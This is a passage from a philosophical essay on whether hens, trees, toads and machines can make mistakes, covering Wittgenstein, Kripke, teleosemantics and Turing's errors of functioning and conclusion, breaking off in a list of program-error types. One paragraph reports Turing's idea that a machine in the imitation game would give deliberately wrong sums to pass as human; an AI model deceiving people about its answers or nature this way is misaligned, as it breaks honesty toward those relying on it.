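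The team's most useful claim is that the hen sitting on a golf ball has made a mistake although nothing is wrong with her. Hens can't tell an egg from something roughly like an egg, so no other hen would do better. If a disease made her topple off the nest, she would fall short of what a hen should be, but when she sits on the golf ball she falls short only in what she is doing.

Mistakes can happen without a malfunction, though a sceptic might say that if Jim adds up a restaurant bill wrongly, some part of his brain must have failed. The team agrees that Jim could have a brain lesion, in which case the lesion is all that matters. But healthy people also get bills wrong, and some errors are a consequence of working well. A fish has to strike quickly at its prey, so it responds to a few features, such as length, colour and shape. If it checked every feature before striking, it would not survive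 long. Anglers can exploit this shortcut, but the fish needs it in order to eat, so it would be odd to call it a malfunction.

Oderberg and colleagues call the hen's mistake unavoidable because they believe no training could rid hens of it, though they don't know whether any farmer has tried. Rats can learn to avoid a poison, so eating it is an avoidable mistake, even for a rat that has never encountered the poison and can't know better.

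The idea that a mistake can be unavoidable seems to conflict with another paper by three members of the team. In *On the nature of mistakes in nature*, Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025) hold that a state can be a mistake only if the agent could have been in a different one. They describe a pitcher plant that closes its trap in dry air to keep its moisture in. Staying open would be a mistake, but not if pitcher plants had no lids, because then they could do nothing else. The same may seem true of the hen, who can't help treating golf balls as eggs.

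The two papers can probably be reconciled. A pitcher plant without a lid has no way of closing, whereas a hen can sit on a thing or leave it alone, but can't make her sitting depend on whether the thing is an egg. Austin and colleagues also present their definition as a first attempt that they expect to discard.

The boundary of malfunction is a harder problem for the theory. Oderberg and colleagues imagine two polar bears. Someone flies one to a desert, and the other stays in an Arctic that suddenly warms. Both overheat and are in exactly the same physical condition. Neither has made a mistake. They are malfunctioning in the sense that they can't keep themselves healthy, but not in the sense of doing something contrary to how polar bears are built. It seems better to keep to the second, narrower sense, as with tools. An overheating bear is then sound until its organs start to fail, like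 the clinical thermometer in the oven.

### One apricot tree

A single fruit tree can go wrong in all of these ways. Take an apricot in an English garden.

In June, a hailstorm breaks two branches off a tree. The tree loses leaves and fruit, but it did nothing to cause this, so the damage is a mere failure.

Suppose the tree also has a mutation that leaves it short of chlorophyll, so its leaves are pale and it grows poorly. The team's papers classify being born with a defective gene as a mere failure and hereditary disease as a malfunction. These classifications are consistent if the first is about how the tree got the gene and the second is about what is wrong with it now. Either way, the tree isn't making a mistake by having pale leaves, and neither is the *aux1* seedling by having wandering roots.

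In the third case, the tree blossoms in a mild February and a frost kills the flowers a few nights later, so it bears no fruit that year. Nothing in the tree is broken, and opening its buds is something the tree does, unlike losing a branch to hail. By the definition, the tree has made a mistake of timing.

*Getting it Wrong* discusses a close parallel in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which turns into an inert spore when food runs out. If the shortage is brief, cells that have become spores fall behind those that kept growing. When food is short, about half the population begins to form spores and releases a toxin that kills the other half. The dead cells release nutrients, which delay or reverse the process, and the change becomes irreversible only when this food is also gone. The team interprets this as protection against committing too early. Apricot buds are protected in a different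 way, because they need weeks of cold before they will respond to warmth. They therefore rarely blossom during a warm week in November, but can during one in February.

If the gardener covers the tree on the night of the frost and saves the crop, the flowering was still a mistake, like the step of the deer that the driver avoided. But if the frost never comes, nothing links the flowering to a lost crop, and the flowering was correct. The tree responded to the same weather in the same way in both cases, so one might object that whether the flowering was a mistake shouldn't depend on what happens several nights later.

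The team answers that mistakes are relative to an environment, and that whether something is a mistake can be settled before anybody is able to know it. This is reasonable. A walker who takes the wrong path at an unmarked fork has gone wrong even though she couldn't have known it from anything at the fork. But one of Oderberg's own examples counts against the team's answer. He imagines someone who drinks boiling water and whose stomach miraculously survives, and he says that this person was lucky but still made a mistake in their ordinary surroundings. If the drinker's act is a mistake despite the luck, it is hard to see why a mild March should keep the tree's early blossom from being one. The difference may be that boiling water nearly always injures people, while early blossom often survives. But that would make frequency part of the standard, and the definition doesn't mention it.

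### Water, salt and the minimal agent

The verdict on the apricot depends on its having done something. The team doubts that anyone can define the difference between acting and being acted on in more basic terms, but offers a test for it, under the name of the "minimal biological agent". It has three parts:

- A thing acts on another if, because of an interaction between them, the first survives and the second ceases to exist or comes into existence, or the second changes in itself while the first does not.
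- A thing acts on itself if one of its parts acts on another of its parts in this way.
- A thing can also act with regard to something outside it without affecting it, if that outside thing is the goal for which it acts on itself. An animal on the lookout for a predator is an example.

None of this requires a mind. An enzyme passes the test because it breaks up another molecule and is still there afterwards. A tree acts on itself when its cells make a bud swell and open.

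Water dissolving salt passes the test too. The water breaks the bonds holding the salt together and is still there after the salt is gone. Oderberg and colleagues raise this case themselves and accept that water is an agent, though not a biological one. Their definition is meant for things we already take to be alive and subject to standards, so it isn't supposed to separate the living from the non-living. They think the capacity to make mistakes does that.

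This reply is consistent, but it gives agency little role in explaining which things can make mistakes. A mistake is an action that threatens a function. If water acts just as truly as a hen does, it is incapable of mistakes only because it has no function, and the theory doesn't explain why hens have functions and water doesn't. Oderberg remarks that no proton ever went the wrong way in a particle accelerator, except relative to what some physicist expected. That is surely right, but the theory of mistakes assumes it without explaining it.

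The test also counts too many events in living things as mistakes. Suppose the wind rubs a thick branch of the apricot against a thin one until the thin one's bark wears through. One part of the tree has changed another without changing itself, so by the second clause the tree has acted on itself. The wound lets in disease, so the action threatens the tree's health, and the tree has apparently made a mistake. But the wind did this to the tree. The team could reply that an organism has powers of its own as an organised whole, and that it isn't using them when its branches rub in the wind. The team does believe organisms have such powers, but the test doesn't mention them.

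Austin and colleagues have a different idea of agency that handles the branch better. They think an agent is at least partly the source of its own activity. Plants are agents but rocks are not, because whatever a rock does comes from outside it. This is close to Fix's view that plants have capacities and rocks have only vulnerabilities. Austin and colleagues' idea is harder to reconcile with the test in *Biological Mistakes*, which a boulder would pass if it rolled over a snail and came away unmarked.

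Oderberg offers a third idea, which seems the most promising. An erupting volcano does things to itself, but a living thing also does them *for* itself, to stay alive and in good condition. An apricot opens its buds for its own sake in this sense, while water doesn't dissolve salt for the sake of anything. But "for itself" already implies a purpose, so if acting has to be understood this way, agency can't help explain where purposes and standards come from.

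Artifacts raise the same difficulty. In a footnote, Oderberg and colleagues concede that tools, buildings and software can make mistakes, but only by reference to a living thing that made them, uses them or has a purpose for them. Oderberg similarly says that a computer that maintains its own operating system appears to do so for itself but really does so for us, and that it would have no purposes at all if there were no people. This agrees with the view that a tool's standard is derived.

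People readily say that a bread knife cuts badly, but they would never say that it made a mistake. Yet the knife acts on the loaf, since it changes the loaf and is hardly changed itself, and if it tears the bread, it departs from the purpose that its maker and user gave it. If acting and having a standard were enough for making mistakes, the knife would seem to have made one. People apparently expect something more, and it would be useful to know what.

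### Only a manner of speaking?

Biologists often write that cells "decide" and that pathogens "fool" antibodies, and nobody takes these words literally. A critic may say that "mistake" is also a metaphor, except when applied to people and perhaps some other animals.

The team answers that standards of correctness are real in biology, so departures from them are real too. They think some cases, such as the fish and the bait, can't be adequately described any other way. A critic who insists that talk of mistakes is metaphorical therefore has to provide a better explanation of the behaviour. They add that if thinking in terms of mistakes proves useful in the laboratory, this will be indirect evidence that the mistakes are real.

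The critic can easily explain the hen's behaviour completely without using the word "mistake". Broody hens sit on roundish objects of about the right size. In the past, such objects were nearly always eggs, so hens that did this had more chicks. The object under this hen is a golf ball. But this explanation includes everything the definition requires, since the hen is doing something that won't achieve the purpose of sitting. It therefore suggests that "mistake", as the team defines it, is shorthand for facts the critic accepts, and doesn't show that the word is a metaphor.

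Words like "fooled" and "tricked" are metaphors when applied to antibodies, because fooling someone means giving them a false belief, and antibodies have no beliefs. The papers use such words freely, which makes the theory look more dependent on metaphor than it is.

Oderberg also argues that biological standards are over and above physics. He imagines a demon that knows every physical and chemical fact about a hungry animal. The animal first follows a path away from its prey, then wanders, and finally follows a path to the prey and eats it. According to Oderberg, the first path was wrong, the second was neither right nor wrong, and the third was right. Physically, however, they are just three different routes, so the demon could not derive these verdicts from the facts it knows. It must either deny that organisms do well or badly, or accept that there is more to the world than physics and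 chemistry.

The argument works only if the demon looks at the three routes in isolation. If the demon also knows that the third route ended in a meal, that meals keep such animals alive, and that the animal's ancestors left descendants because they found prey, a selected-effects theorist will say that the demon has everything it needs. Oderberg could reply that none of these facts makes staying alive *good* for the animal. This is the same dispute that Searle and Garson have about whether a causal history can supply a standard.

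The objection from anthropomorphism is that "mistake" is a human concept that involves ideas of freedom, negligence and responsibility. Frost (2026) comes close to this view in *Mistakes*, where he regards people as distinctively responsible for their mistakes, quite unlike most other natural things. Oderberg and colleagues reply that the same objection would apply to attention and desire. Human attention has features that no other animal's has, but people rightly say that a cat is attending to a mousehole. A concept we first learn from the human case may still apply to other cases.

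That reply is fair for cats but weaker for trees and enzymes. A cat's attention resembles a person's in many ways, and so does its pouncing on the wrong animal. To apply the word "mistake" to an enzyme, we have to remove awareness, learning and any real sense of trying, which leaves a molecule reacting in a way that harms the body it belongs to. We can still call this a mistake, and the team clearly defines the word for that use, but it then adds little to "harmful reaction".

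Biologists who hear of mistakes in nature tend to think first of errors in copying DNA. These are surprisingly awkward for the theory because some mutations are beneficial, and evolution depends on them. The team therefore regards a miscopied stretch of DNA as neutral in itself. Whether it is an error depends on what it does to the organism in its environment. They imagine a two-headed fruit fly that would do badly today, but somebody might freeze it for a thousand years and revive it in a world that suits it.

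If DNA is only information, it can't do anything, so it can't make mistakes. It is more plausible that the enzymes that copy it make them, because they build the new strand and also correct it. The team describes how one of these enzymes, RNA polymerase, can pause, back up and cut out a building block it has put in the wrong place.

This second point undermines the first. An enzyme that corrects its copies removes whatever doesn't match the original, whether the change is harmful or beneficial. This suggests that the enzyme's function is to copy faithfully. If so, every miscopy departs from that function and is a mistake under the first clause of the definition, whatever it does for the organism. The team could avoid this by saying, as they do in their summary, that the standard for enzymes is the benefit of the organism. But then an enzyme that miscopied a gene in a helpful way would have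 made no mistake, though biologists would still call it a copying error. It would be simpler to accept that one event can be a mistake by the enzyme and lucky for the organism, just as the hen's mistake is useful to the farmer.

### Heating a nest

The team hopes the theory will suggest new experiments. *Getting it Wrong* proposes one on birds' nests, which have to be at the right temperature for the eggs to develop. Experimenters would heat the nests while the birds were still building them. The theory predicts that the birds will compensate, perhaps in several ways, but always with the goal of making a nest fit for hatching eggs. In a variation, experimenters would limit the number of building materials. The theory predicts that the birds will then respond to some sign of the nest's quality, not to how many pieces are missing.

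These would be worthwhile experiments, but they wouldn't test the theory of mistakes. Anyone who thinks birds control the temperature of their nests would expect them to compensate, whether or not they believe in biological mistakes. And if the birds carried on as usual and the eggs died, supporters of the theory could call this a mistake, possibly an unavoidable one. The prediction about building materials is riskier, since the birds might keep some sort of count. But that result would refute only a guess about which cues birds use, not the definition of a mistake.

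Oderberg and colleagues more or less admit this. They say that a biologist could arrive at the same hypotheses without thinking about mistakes, and that the theory's value lies in organising such ideas. For example, they ask whether blood platelets, which start a clot when they meet the protein collagen, might also respond to proteins that merely resemble it. They note that researchers had already set off platelets with an artificial collagen-like molecule in 1997. One of those researchers, Jonathan Gibbins, is now a member of their team.

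The claim that all living systems can make mistakes would also be hard to refute by experiment. *Getting it Wrong* describes it as a principle to guide research, not as something anyone can prove. Oderberg considers a very simple organism that never has an opportunity to err in its perfectly stable environment, and replies that it would err in slightly different circumstances.

The vocabulary can still help people decide where to look for a remedy. A grower who loses the apricot crop to frost every other year could spend a long time searching the trees for a disease. If the trees are healthy and just flower too early, the remedy to try is a later-flowering variety.

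## Whether error requires grasping a rule

An apricot tree that blossoms too early has no idea when it ought to blossom, and the theory of biological mistakes doesn't require it to have one. Many philosophers would say that the theory leaves out the most important thing about a mistake. In their view, only someone who can follow a rule can break one, so a tree or a hen can come to harm but can't get anything wrong. This would explain why nobody says that a bread knife made a mistake. The view owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* appeared in 1953.

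### Where seeming right is being right

In §258, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a recurring sensation and writes "S" whenever it comes. He can't explain in ordinary words which sensation he means, so he concentrates on it and resolves to use "S" for the same one in future. A week later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If he has misremembered the original, he could not find out, because his only test is his own impression that the two sensations match. The diarist is tempted to think that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and Wittgenstein concludes that the word "right" has no use in such a case.

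*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* explains that "table" is a word rather than a squiggle because some uses of it are clearly correct and others clearly incorrect. "S", the sign in Wittgenstein's diary example, lacks this contrast. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* takes a remark soon afterwards to mean that the diary entry has no function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a long-standing disagreement among scholars about how to read these passages, but the standard in the diary clearly depends entirely on the opinion of the person using it.

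The diarist both sets his standard and is the only judge of whether he has met it, so the standard changes whenever his impression does. But nothing seems right or wrong to an apricot tree, so it has no impressions that could undermine its standard. A follower of Wittgenstein may reply that a thing can't be wrong if nothing seems right to it, because being wrong means taking something as right when it isn't. The diary example doesn't establish this further claim.

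In §§193–194, Wittgenstein describes how people given a drawing of a crank and a piston work out how the piston must move when the crank turns, as if its movements were already inside the machine. They forget that real parts can bend, break off or melt. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, traces the example to kinematics, a science of machines that Wittgenstein met while training as an engineer. The German engineer Franz Reuleaux treated the parts of a machine as perfectly rigid, so that their shapes and arrangement alone determined how they moved. Gandon thinks Wittgenstein accepted this as engineering and objected only to philosophers who imagined that every rule determines its applications in the same way.

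Wittgenstein remarked in 1930 that a machine "has not committed itself to anything", and that how it ought to work is our interpretation of it. If a piston jams, the iron has still moved as the forces on it made it move, and only someone who compares it with the design drawing can say that it moved wrongly.

### A machine that fell from the sky

The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed these remarks into an argument about what machines compute. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs a fuller version from a lecture that Kripke gave in Austria in 1984, in which he spoke for himself. Kripke was criticising functionalism, one version of which compares the mind to a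 program running on the brain. Take a machine that appears to multiply. Kripke's argument that its physical nature can't settle whether it really does so runs roughly as follows:

- Any real machine has a limited memory. This is enough for adding, which a machine can do column by column while remembering only what to carry. But multiplying longer and longer numbers takes more and more storage, so no real machine gives the product of every pair of numbers.
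- A programmer can write a program that would multiply numbers of any size, but a physical machine carries it out imperfectly. The machine will occasionally slip, and eventually it will break down for good.
- Everything the machine does in its lifetime will therefore fit other functions as well as it fits multiplication. Burgess calls one of them "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product of numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise.
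- It doesn't help to reply that the machine would multiply if it never malfunctioned. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, so this reply assumes that the machine is supposed to multiply and not to nultiply.
- Physics doesn't say which of these the machine is supposed to do. With ordinary machines, people know the answer because a designer intended one of them.

Kripke suggests that people overlook the problem because the machines they deal with have makers. Suppose a brass box fell from the sky, with two number wheels and a window that shows their sum, except that when the sum is over 99 the number shown is ten too low, because one gear has a gap where a tooth might be. An engineer can measure the gap and predict every reading from it, but she can't tell from the measurements whether the gap is a fault. A rough edge would show that a tooth had snapped off, but a maker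 might have snapped it off on purpose. If the box never had a maker, then on Kripke's view there is no further fact that would settle whether the gap is a fault.

Burgess points out that "This machine is malfunctioning" is logically incomplete, even though it looks like a description of one object, because a machine malfunctions only when considered as carrying out a particular program. Once somebody names the program, it is arguably a physical question whether the machine has departed from it. This is much like Geach's view that a thing can be bad only as a particular kind of thing.

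Kripke also objected more generally to explaining standards by dispositions, that is, by how a thing would behave in various circumstances. Someone who means addition by the plus sign should answer 125 when asked for 57 plus 68. If she tends to forget to carry, she will say 115. If the right answer were the one she was disposed to give, 115 would be right, and she could never go wrong through a bad habit. Petit's *Meaning as a Normative Stance* (2017) quotes Kripke's conclusion that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

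This is a strong argument against inferring a thing's standard from its present behaviour. It is less clear that only a designer's intention can supply that standard. Burgess compares the Jarvik artificial heart, whose inventor meant it to pump blood, with the hearts people are born with. If natural hearts are a product of natural selection, he says, then they pump blood, but that is not what they are for, because selection involves no agent and no intention. Selected-effects theorists deny that being for something requires an agent or an intention.

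The *aux1* root suggests that they have a case. The problem of limited capacity hardly arises for roots, because turning downward doesn't involve an endless table of correct answers. The problem of breakdown does arise, since someone could ask whether the root is a faulty downward-growing root or a perfectly good wandering one. But unlike the brass box, thale cress has a history that bears on the question, because it did not spread in the wild by having roots that wandered.

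### Who could correct a cell?

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo's *The only wrong cell is the dead one* criticizes enactivists, who hold that a living thing sets its own norm by maintaining itself as a distinct individual. The paper argues that this view is circular. On the enactivist account, an organism distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its actions, a movement counts as an action because it follows a norm, and the norm is to remain distinct from the surroundings.

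Heras-Escribano and colleagues propose that dispositions are enough to explain what simple organisms do. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, and a neuron is disposed to open its sodium channels when it receives a stimulus. In their view, norms apply when something can hold a disposition back. Manolo, a heavy smoker, lights a cigarette whenever he sees one, until his doctor warns him about his lungs. He still has the urge, but he now has a rule against giving in to it. Nobody can correct a bacterium in this way, so they think norms don't apply to its behaviour.

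Heras-Escribano and colleagues also rely on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil does well up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and insists that this is what the teacher had asked for. He can interpret the rule so that everything he does agrees with it. If he were the only judge, no answer could be wrong, and he would be in the same position as the diarist. They conclude that a rule-follower has to be able to distinguish "it is correct" from "it seems correct to me", and that nobody could learn this distinction without correction from others. On their view, norms are therefore social institutions, and a cell can fail to survive but cannot behave incorrectly.

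The philosopher of social science Peter Winch held that following a rule is inseparable from the possibility of a mistake. Roth (2003), in *"Mistakes"*, agrees that rules imply possible mistakes but denies that mistakes imply rules. He mentions a television dating show on which a contestant tries something hopeless to impress the other. This is a mistake, but no social rule lists what impresses people. Roth also uses J. L. Austin's example of a man who shoots his neighbour's donkey, mistaking it for his own. These examples show that a mistake need not break a rule, but they don't show that a cell can make mistakes, because the people in them all have beliefs and aims.

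Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that cells have goals and can succeed or fail at them, so they disagree with the theory of biological mistakes partly about whether to call such a failure an error. But they also claim that where there are only dispositions, nobody can distinguish a failure due to the cell from one due to a hostile environment. Thale cress is a counterexample, because botanists can tell a healthy seedling whose roots wander in orbit from an *aux1* mutant whose roots wander on Earth, even though plants don't correct each other.

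Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018), in *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, add that a person can succeed without acting correctly, or act correctly without succeeding. A pupil whose two mistakes in a sum cancel out gets the right answer without adding correctly. They draw this distinction for human behaviour, but plants show a similar gap. An *aux1* root may grow downward for a while by chance, and the bean in the dark cupboard grows as it should but still starves.

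Toribio (2008) reports in *Normativity: the Hard Problem* that the American philosopher John Haugeland objected to the social view because it does not distinguish what a community accepts from what is true. If a whole village believes that a well is safe but its water is poisonous, all the villagers are wrong, even if nobody can correct them. The community can provide a check on how things seem to each villager, but not on how things seem to all of them.

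One of the three authors later changed his mind about solitary creatures. In *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, de Pinedo García (2020) considers Robinson Crusoe, who can make resolutions on his island and notice when he has broken them. Crusoe isn't a decisive case, because he learned about error from other people. But de Pinedo García now reads Wittgenstein as ruling out only a rule that one individual alone *could* follow. On this reading, a creature can act by a rule if another in the same position could act in a similar way to reach its goals. A frog that never catches a fly dies whether or not anybody is watching, and he thinks people judge its efforts as they do because catching flies matters to the frog.

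He does not think that this makes the frog's error a plain biological fact. On his account, treating something as an agent means taking an evaluative attitude towards it, and this attitude is neither a description nor a useful fiction. This is hard to reconcile with his remark about the frog. If the frog would have failed with nobody there to evaluate it, someone who takes the attitude seems to be recognising a failure that exists without it.

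### The toad and the cardboard worm

In experiments that began in the late 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard past toads. When a strip moved lengthwise, like a crawling worm, hungry toads turned towards it and snapped. They usually ignored the same strip when it moved past standing on end. It seems natural to say the toads took the cardboard for a worm. This would be a misrepresentation, a state that represents the world as it is not, even though toads have no rules and no community to correct them.

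A simple causal theory can't explain the toad's error. If a state in the toad's brain represents whatever causes it, and cardboard strips cause it, then it represents worms or cardboard strips, and the toad was right. Toribio describes this general difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, with the example of someone who takes a horse for a cow in the dark. If the thought means "cow, or horse in the dark", then it is true. This is the diarist's trouble in another form, because a state can't be wrong if whatever sets it off counts as right.

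Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander all try to solve the problem by asking what the state is for. They differ over the details:

- For Millikan, what matters is how the rest of the animal uses the state. The toad's brain state makes it snap, and snapping fed the toad's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. The state therefore represents food, and it is false of the cardboard.
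- Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A petrol gauge can stick at "full" when the tank is empty and still have the job of indicating how much petrol there is. Similarly, an animal's inner state may fail to indicate what it is supposed to indicate.
- Neander looks at what the visual system is supposed to respond to. Toads evolved cells that react to small, elongated things moving lengthwise, so that is what their activity represents.

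On Neander's account, the toad's visual system correctly represents the cardboard as a small, elongated thing moving lengthwise, even though the toad doesn't get a meal. Her theory still allows for misrepresentation, as when brain damage makes a toad react to a large snail the way it should react to a worm.

### Fly, food or small dark thing?

The same dispute about what an animal's state represents arises for frogs and flies, which philosophers discuss more often. The frog's state could represent a fly, food, or a small dark thing that moves. In a frog's normal surroundings, nearly everything that fit one of these descriptions also fit the others. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't determine which description is correct, since frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark things ate the same prey.

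Millikan can reply that frogs survived because the things they swallowed were nourishing, not because they were dark, which is a good explanation of why the snapping spread. Neander can reply that a visual system can respond to nourishment only through shape, size and movement, and that scientists who study frogs' eyes describe them in these terms. Her reply explains well how the eyes contribute to the snapping. Both facts belong to the same history, so it isn't obvious that we have to choose between them.

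Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them downward, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If someone moves one to the southern hemisphere, it swims up towards the oxygen. If the magnet's function is to indicate the direction of safe water, the bacterium has misrepresented that direction, but if its function is only to indicate magnetic north, the magnet worked perfectly. Dretske thought nothing about such a simple organism settled which function the magnet has, and he looked for clear misrepresentation in animals that can learn to use new signs of the same thing.

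The problem resembles Kripke's, because the frog's history fits both "food" and "small dark thing", just as the machine's record fitted both multiplication and nultiplication. History seems to leave more than one candidate, though it does rule some out. On all of these theories, the toad's state does not represent "worm or laboratory cardboard", because cardboard never helped a toad to leave offspring and so doesn't explain why toads have the state.

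The toad's snap still went wrong, whether its brain represented food or a small moving thing, because snapping is for catching food and the toad got cardboard. We can be confident of that error even while it remains in dispute whether the toad also misperceived the cardboard.

### Can a sound animal misrepresent?

Haugeland thought that biology could explain malfunction but not misrepresentation. He imagined a species of bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the yellow ones where its ancestors lived were poisonous. He saw no grounds for saying that a healthy bird that rejects a rare harmless yellow butterfly has mistaken it for a poisonous one. The bird's response can only mean whatever normally triggers it, which is a yellow butterfly, and one was there.

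Toribio disagrees. The response to yellow is useful to such birds because it keeps them away from poison. When it makes a bird avoid harmless food, something has gone wrong, even though the bird itself is functioning properly. Toribio compares this with a person who falls on the twelve steps outside her house because an optical illusion makes her see only ten. The person's eyes and brain are working properly, yet she misrepresents the number of steps. If she had fallen because of arthritis, that would have been a malfunction without any misrepresentation.

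An arthritic joint and a heart that doesn't pump both malfunction, but neither is false, so malfunction can't be what makes something a misrepresentation. To misrepresent, a thing needs a state that its other parts can use successfully only if the world is a certain way. A state like this can occur at the wrong time in a healthy animal. So a theory can base misrepresentation on function without basing it on malfunction, and Haugeland's objection applies only to a theory that confuses the two.

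Toribio calls errors like the bird's "mindless misrepresentation" and contrasts them with cognitive errors, for which someone is answerable. For example, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion is false even if nothing he ever does depends on the cities' sizes, whereas the bird's response is wrong only because it fails at a task. Toribio thinks theories based on function can explain the bird's error but not Joe's.

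Toribio marks the difference by responsibility, which seems to be the wrong criterion. In one of her legal examples, Ngok Keir heard a noise outside his house in Sudan and threw his fish spear at what he believed was a monkey. He killed a woman who was cutting grain. The court acquitted him because monkeys often raided the crops there and he hadn't known she was human. Toribio compares his case to mindless misrepresentation because he wasn't to blame. But Keir could say what he had believed and why, and he could understand afterwards that it was false. In this he is like Joe and unlike the bird. People differ from the bird because they have reasons they can examine, whether or not they are to blame.

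### The stopped clock

Being broken is different from showing the wrong time. Suppose a kitchen clock stopped at ten past four. It is broken all day, but anyone who trusts it will get the time wrong at nine in the morning and right, by luck, at ten past four. A clock that runs perfectly can also show the wrong time. If nobody adjusts it when summer time begins, it will be an hour slow.

The stopped clock is still broken when its owner packs it in a crate and forgets about it, like the blunt knife in the drawer, but it is odd to say that it is wrong about the time while it is in there. The position of its hands stands for a time only because people read clocks in a certain way, so a stopped clock is wrong only for those who read it. Shops often set the watches in their windows to about ten past ten because it looks attractive, and nobody complains that they are wrong, since nobody reads them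 for the time.

The toad's brain state can be wrong for the toad, not only for the scientists who interpret it, because the toad itself uses the state. The state sets off the toad's tongue, and when there is no food, the toad goes hungry. It would have wasted its snap even if nobody had ever studied toads. The clock does nothing with the position of its hands and loses nothing when they are wrong. Its standard comes from the people who look at it.

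A defender of the social view could object that the toad's tongue doesn't *read* anything. That is true, and it is why the toad doesn't believe something false in the way that a person misled by a clock does. But a person reading a clock both understands what the hands mean and has a use for them, such as catching a train, that goes badly if they are wrong. The toad lacks the understanding but still has a use for its state, which is enough for the state to fail, though not for the toad to understand that it has failed.

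### Being subject to a standard and being guided by it

A British tourist who drives on the left on Route 66 has broken American traffic law, even if she never wondered which side Americans drive on. She is subject to the law, meaning that it applies to what she does and she can comply with it or not. But she isn't guided by it, because her idea of what the law requires plays no part in how she drives.

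A person can also conform to a standard without being guided by it. Petit describes a child who has never learned chess and happens to move a rook in a straight line on an empty board. The move agrees with the rules, but the child is not following them. A diagonal move would hardly have been illegal, because nobody was playing. So some standards apply only to people who take part in a practice, while traffic law, for example, applies to anyone on the road.

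It is hard to say what being guided by a rule requires. Many philosophers answer that a person must intend to conform to the rule. Petit reports an objection by Paul Boghossian, and a similar one by Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. To form the intention, a person has to think meaningfully about the rule. If thinking meaningfully is itself rule-following, it requires an earlier intention, and so on without end.

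Hannah Ginsborg suggests that guidance depends on understanding instead. She uses Wittgenstein's example of a builder's assistant who brings a slab whenever the builder calls "Slab!" An assistant who did this like a jack-in-the-box would not be following the order, because he also has to see that bringing a slab is appropriate. Petit agrees that understanding is necessary, but thinks that it shows in how people behave and is not a further event in the mind. Gilbert Ryle had made a related point about clocks and circus seals. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but intelligence requires someone "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated" (quoted by Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García).

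The apricot tree, the toad and the knife are subject to standards without being guided by them in Ginsborg's or Ryle's sense. Those who think that only rule-followers can err have to give up the premise that a thing is subject to a standard only if it can apply that standard itself. The tourist is one counterexample. A more awkward one is Kripke's multiplying machine, which malfunctions because it departs from the program its designer had in mind, although it grasps nothing.

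Those who hold that error requires grasping a rule could retreat to the weaker premise that someone must have the standard in mind, as lawmakers did with traffic law and designers do with programs. But applying this premise to a dandelion on waste ground just means denying that natural selection or the way a kind lives can supply a standard. Wittgenstein's diary example doesn't support that denial. It shows that a standard can't consist in whatever seems right to the one who uses it, and nobody thinks a dandelion's standard is of that sort.

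Millikan and those who agree with her have to give up the premise that an account of the toad's error also explains Joe's. Someone may eventually explain human thought by starting from toads, but they will need more than the fact that snapping was useful in the past. After several failures, a toad may change its behaviour and stop snapping at a cardboard strip, whereas Joe, if somebody repeats his two facts about the cities to him, can see that they never supported what he said.

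## Errors in computers and language models

A computer has a designer and a use, as a bread knife does, but it also produces numbers and sentences that people can read as true or false. It can therefore be in perfect working order and still print something false. The British mathematician Alan Turing pointed this out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

### Turing's two kinds of error

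Turing's paper proposes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing also lists things that people supposed no machine could ever do, such as falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. He finds the last claim curious and is tempted to ask whether machines are any worse for not making mistakes.

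Turing first considers what the claim would mean in the game. The interrogator might be able to unmask the machine by setting it sums, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would include some wrong answers to confuse the interrogator. One of his sample exchanges may be an example, though he doesn't point it out. A player asked to add 34957 and 70764 waits thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by a hundred. If a machine gave that answer to pass for a person, the answer would be false, but the program would have done what its author wanted.

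Turing then argues that the claim confuses two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave differently from how its designers intended. It makes an error of conclusion when its output has a meaning, as equations and English sentences do, and is false. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical descriptions with no parts that could break. Such machines can't make errors of functioning, by definition, and Turing accepts that in this sense machines never make mistakes. But he sees no reason why a machine couldn't make errors of conclusion. It might just type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might draw general conclusions from observations, as scientists do, which is bound to give false results occasionally.

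In this last example, nobody need have done anything wrong. If a machine has records of ten thousand swans, all white, and prints "all swans are white", its conclusion is false, but the hardware is sound and the method is reasonable. An error of conclusion therefore doesn't require a design failure, though some do result from one. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, instead describe Turing's errors of conclusion as failures in a program's design.

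### Errors by programmers and errors by machines

A miscomputation is a computing process that departs from what it was supposed to compute. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified miscomputations and argued that malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually understand it, is only one type. According to Buda and colleagues, the classification follows the stages by which people turn an intention into a running machine.

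A program that identifies leap years can illustrate this. In the modern calendar, every fourth year is a leap year, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not.

- *Mistakes* are errors in understanding what the program should do. The person who writes the specification believes that every fourth year is a leap year, without exception.
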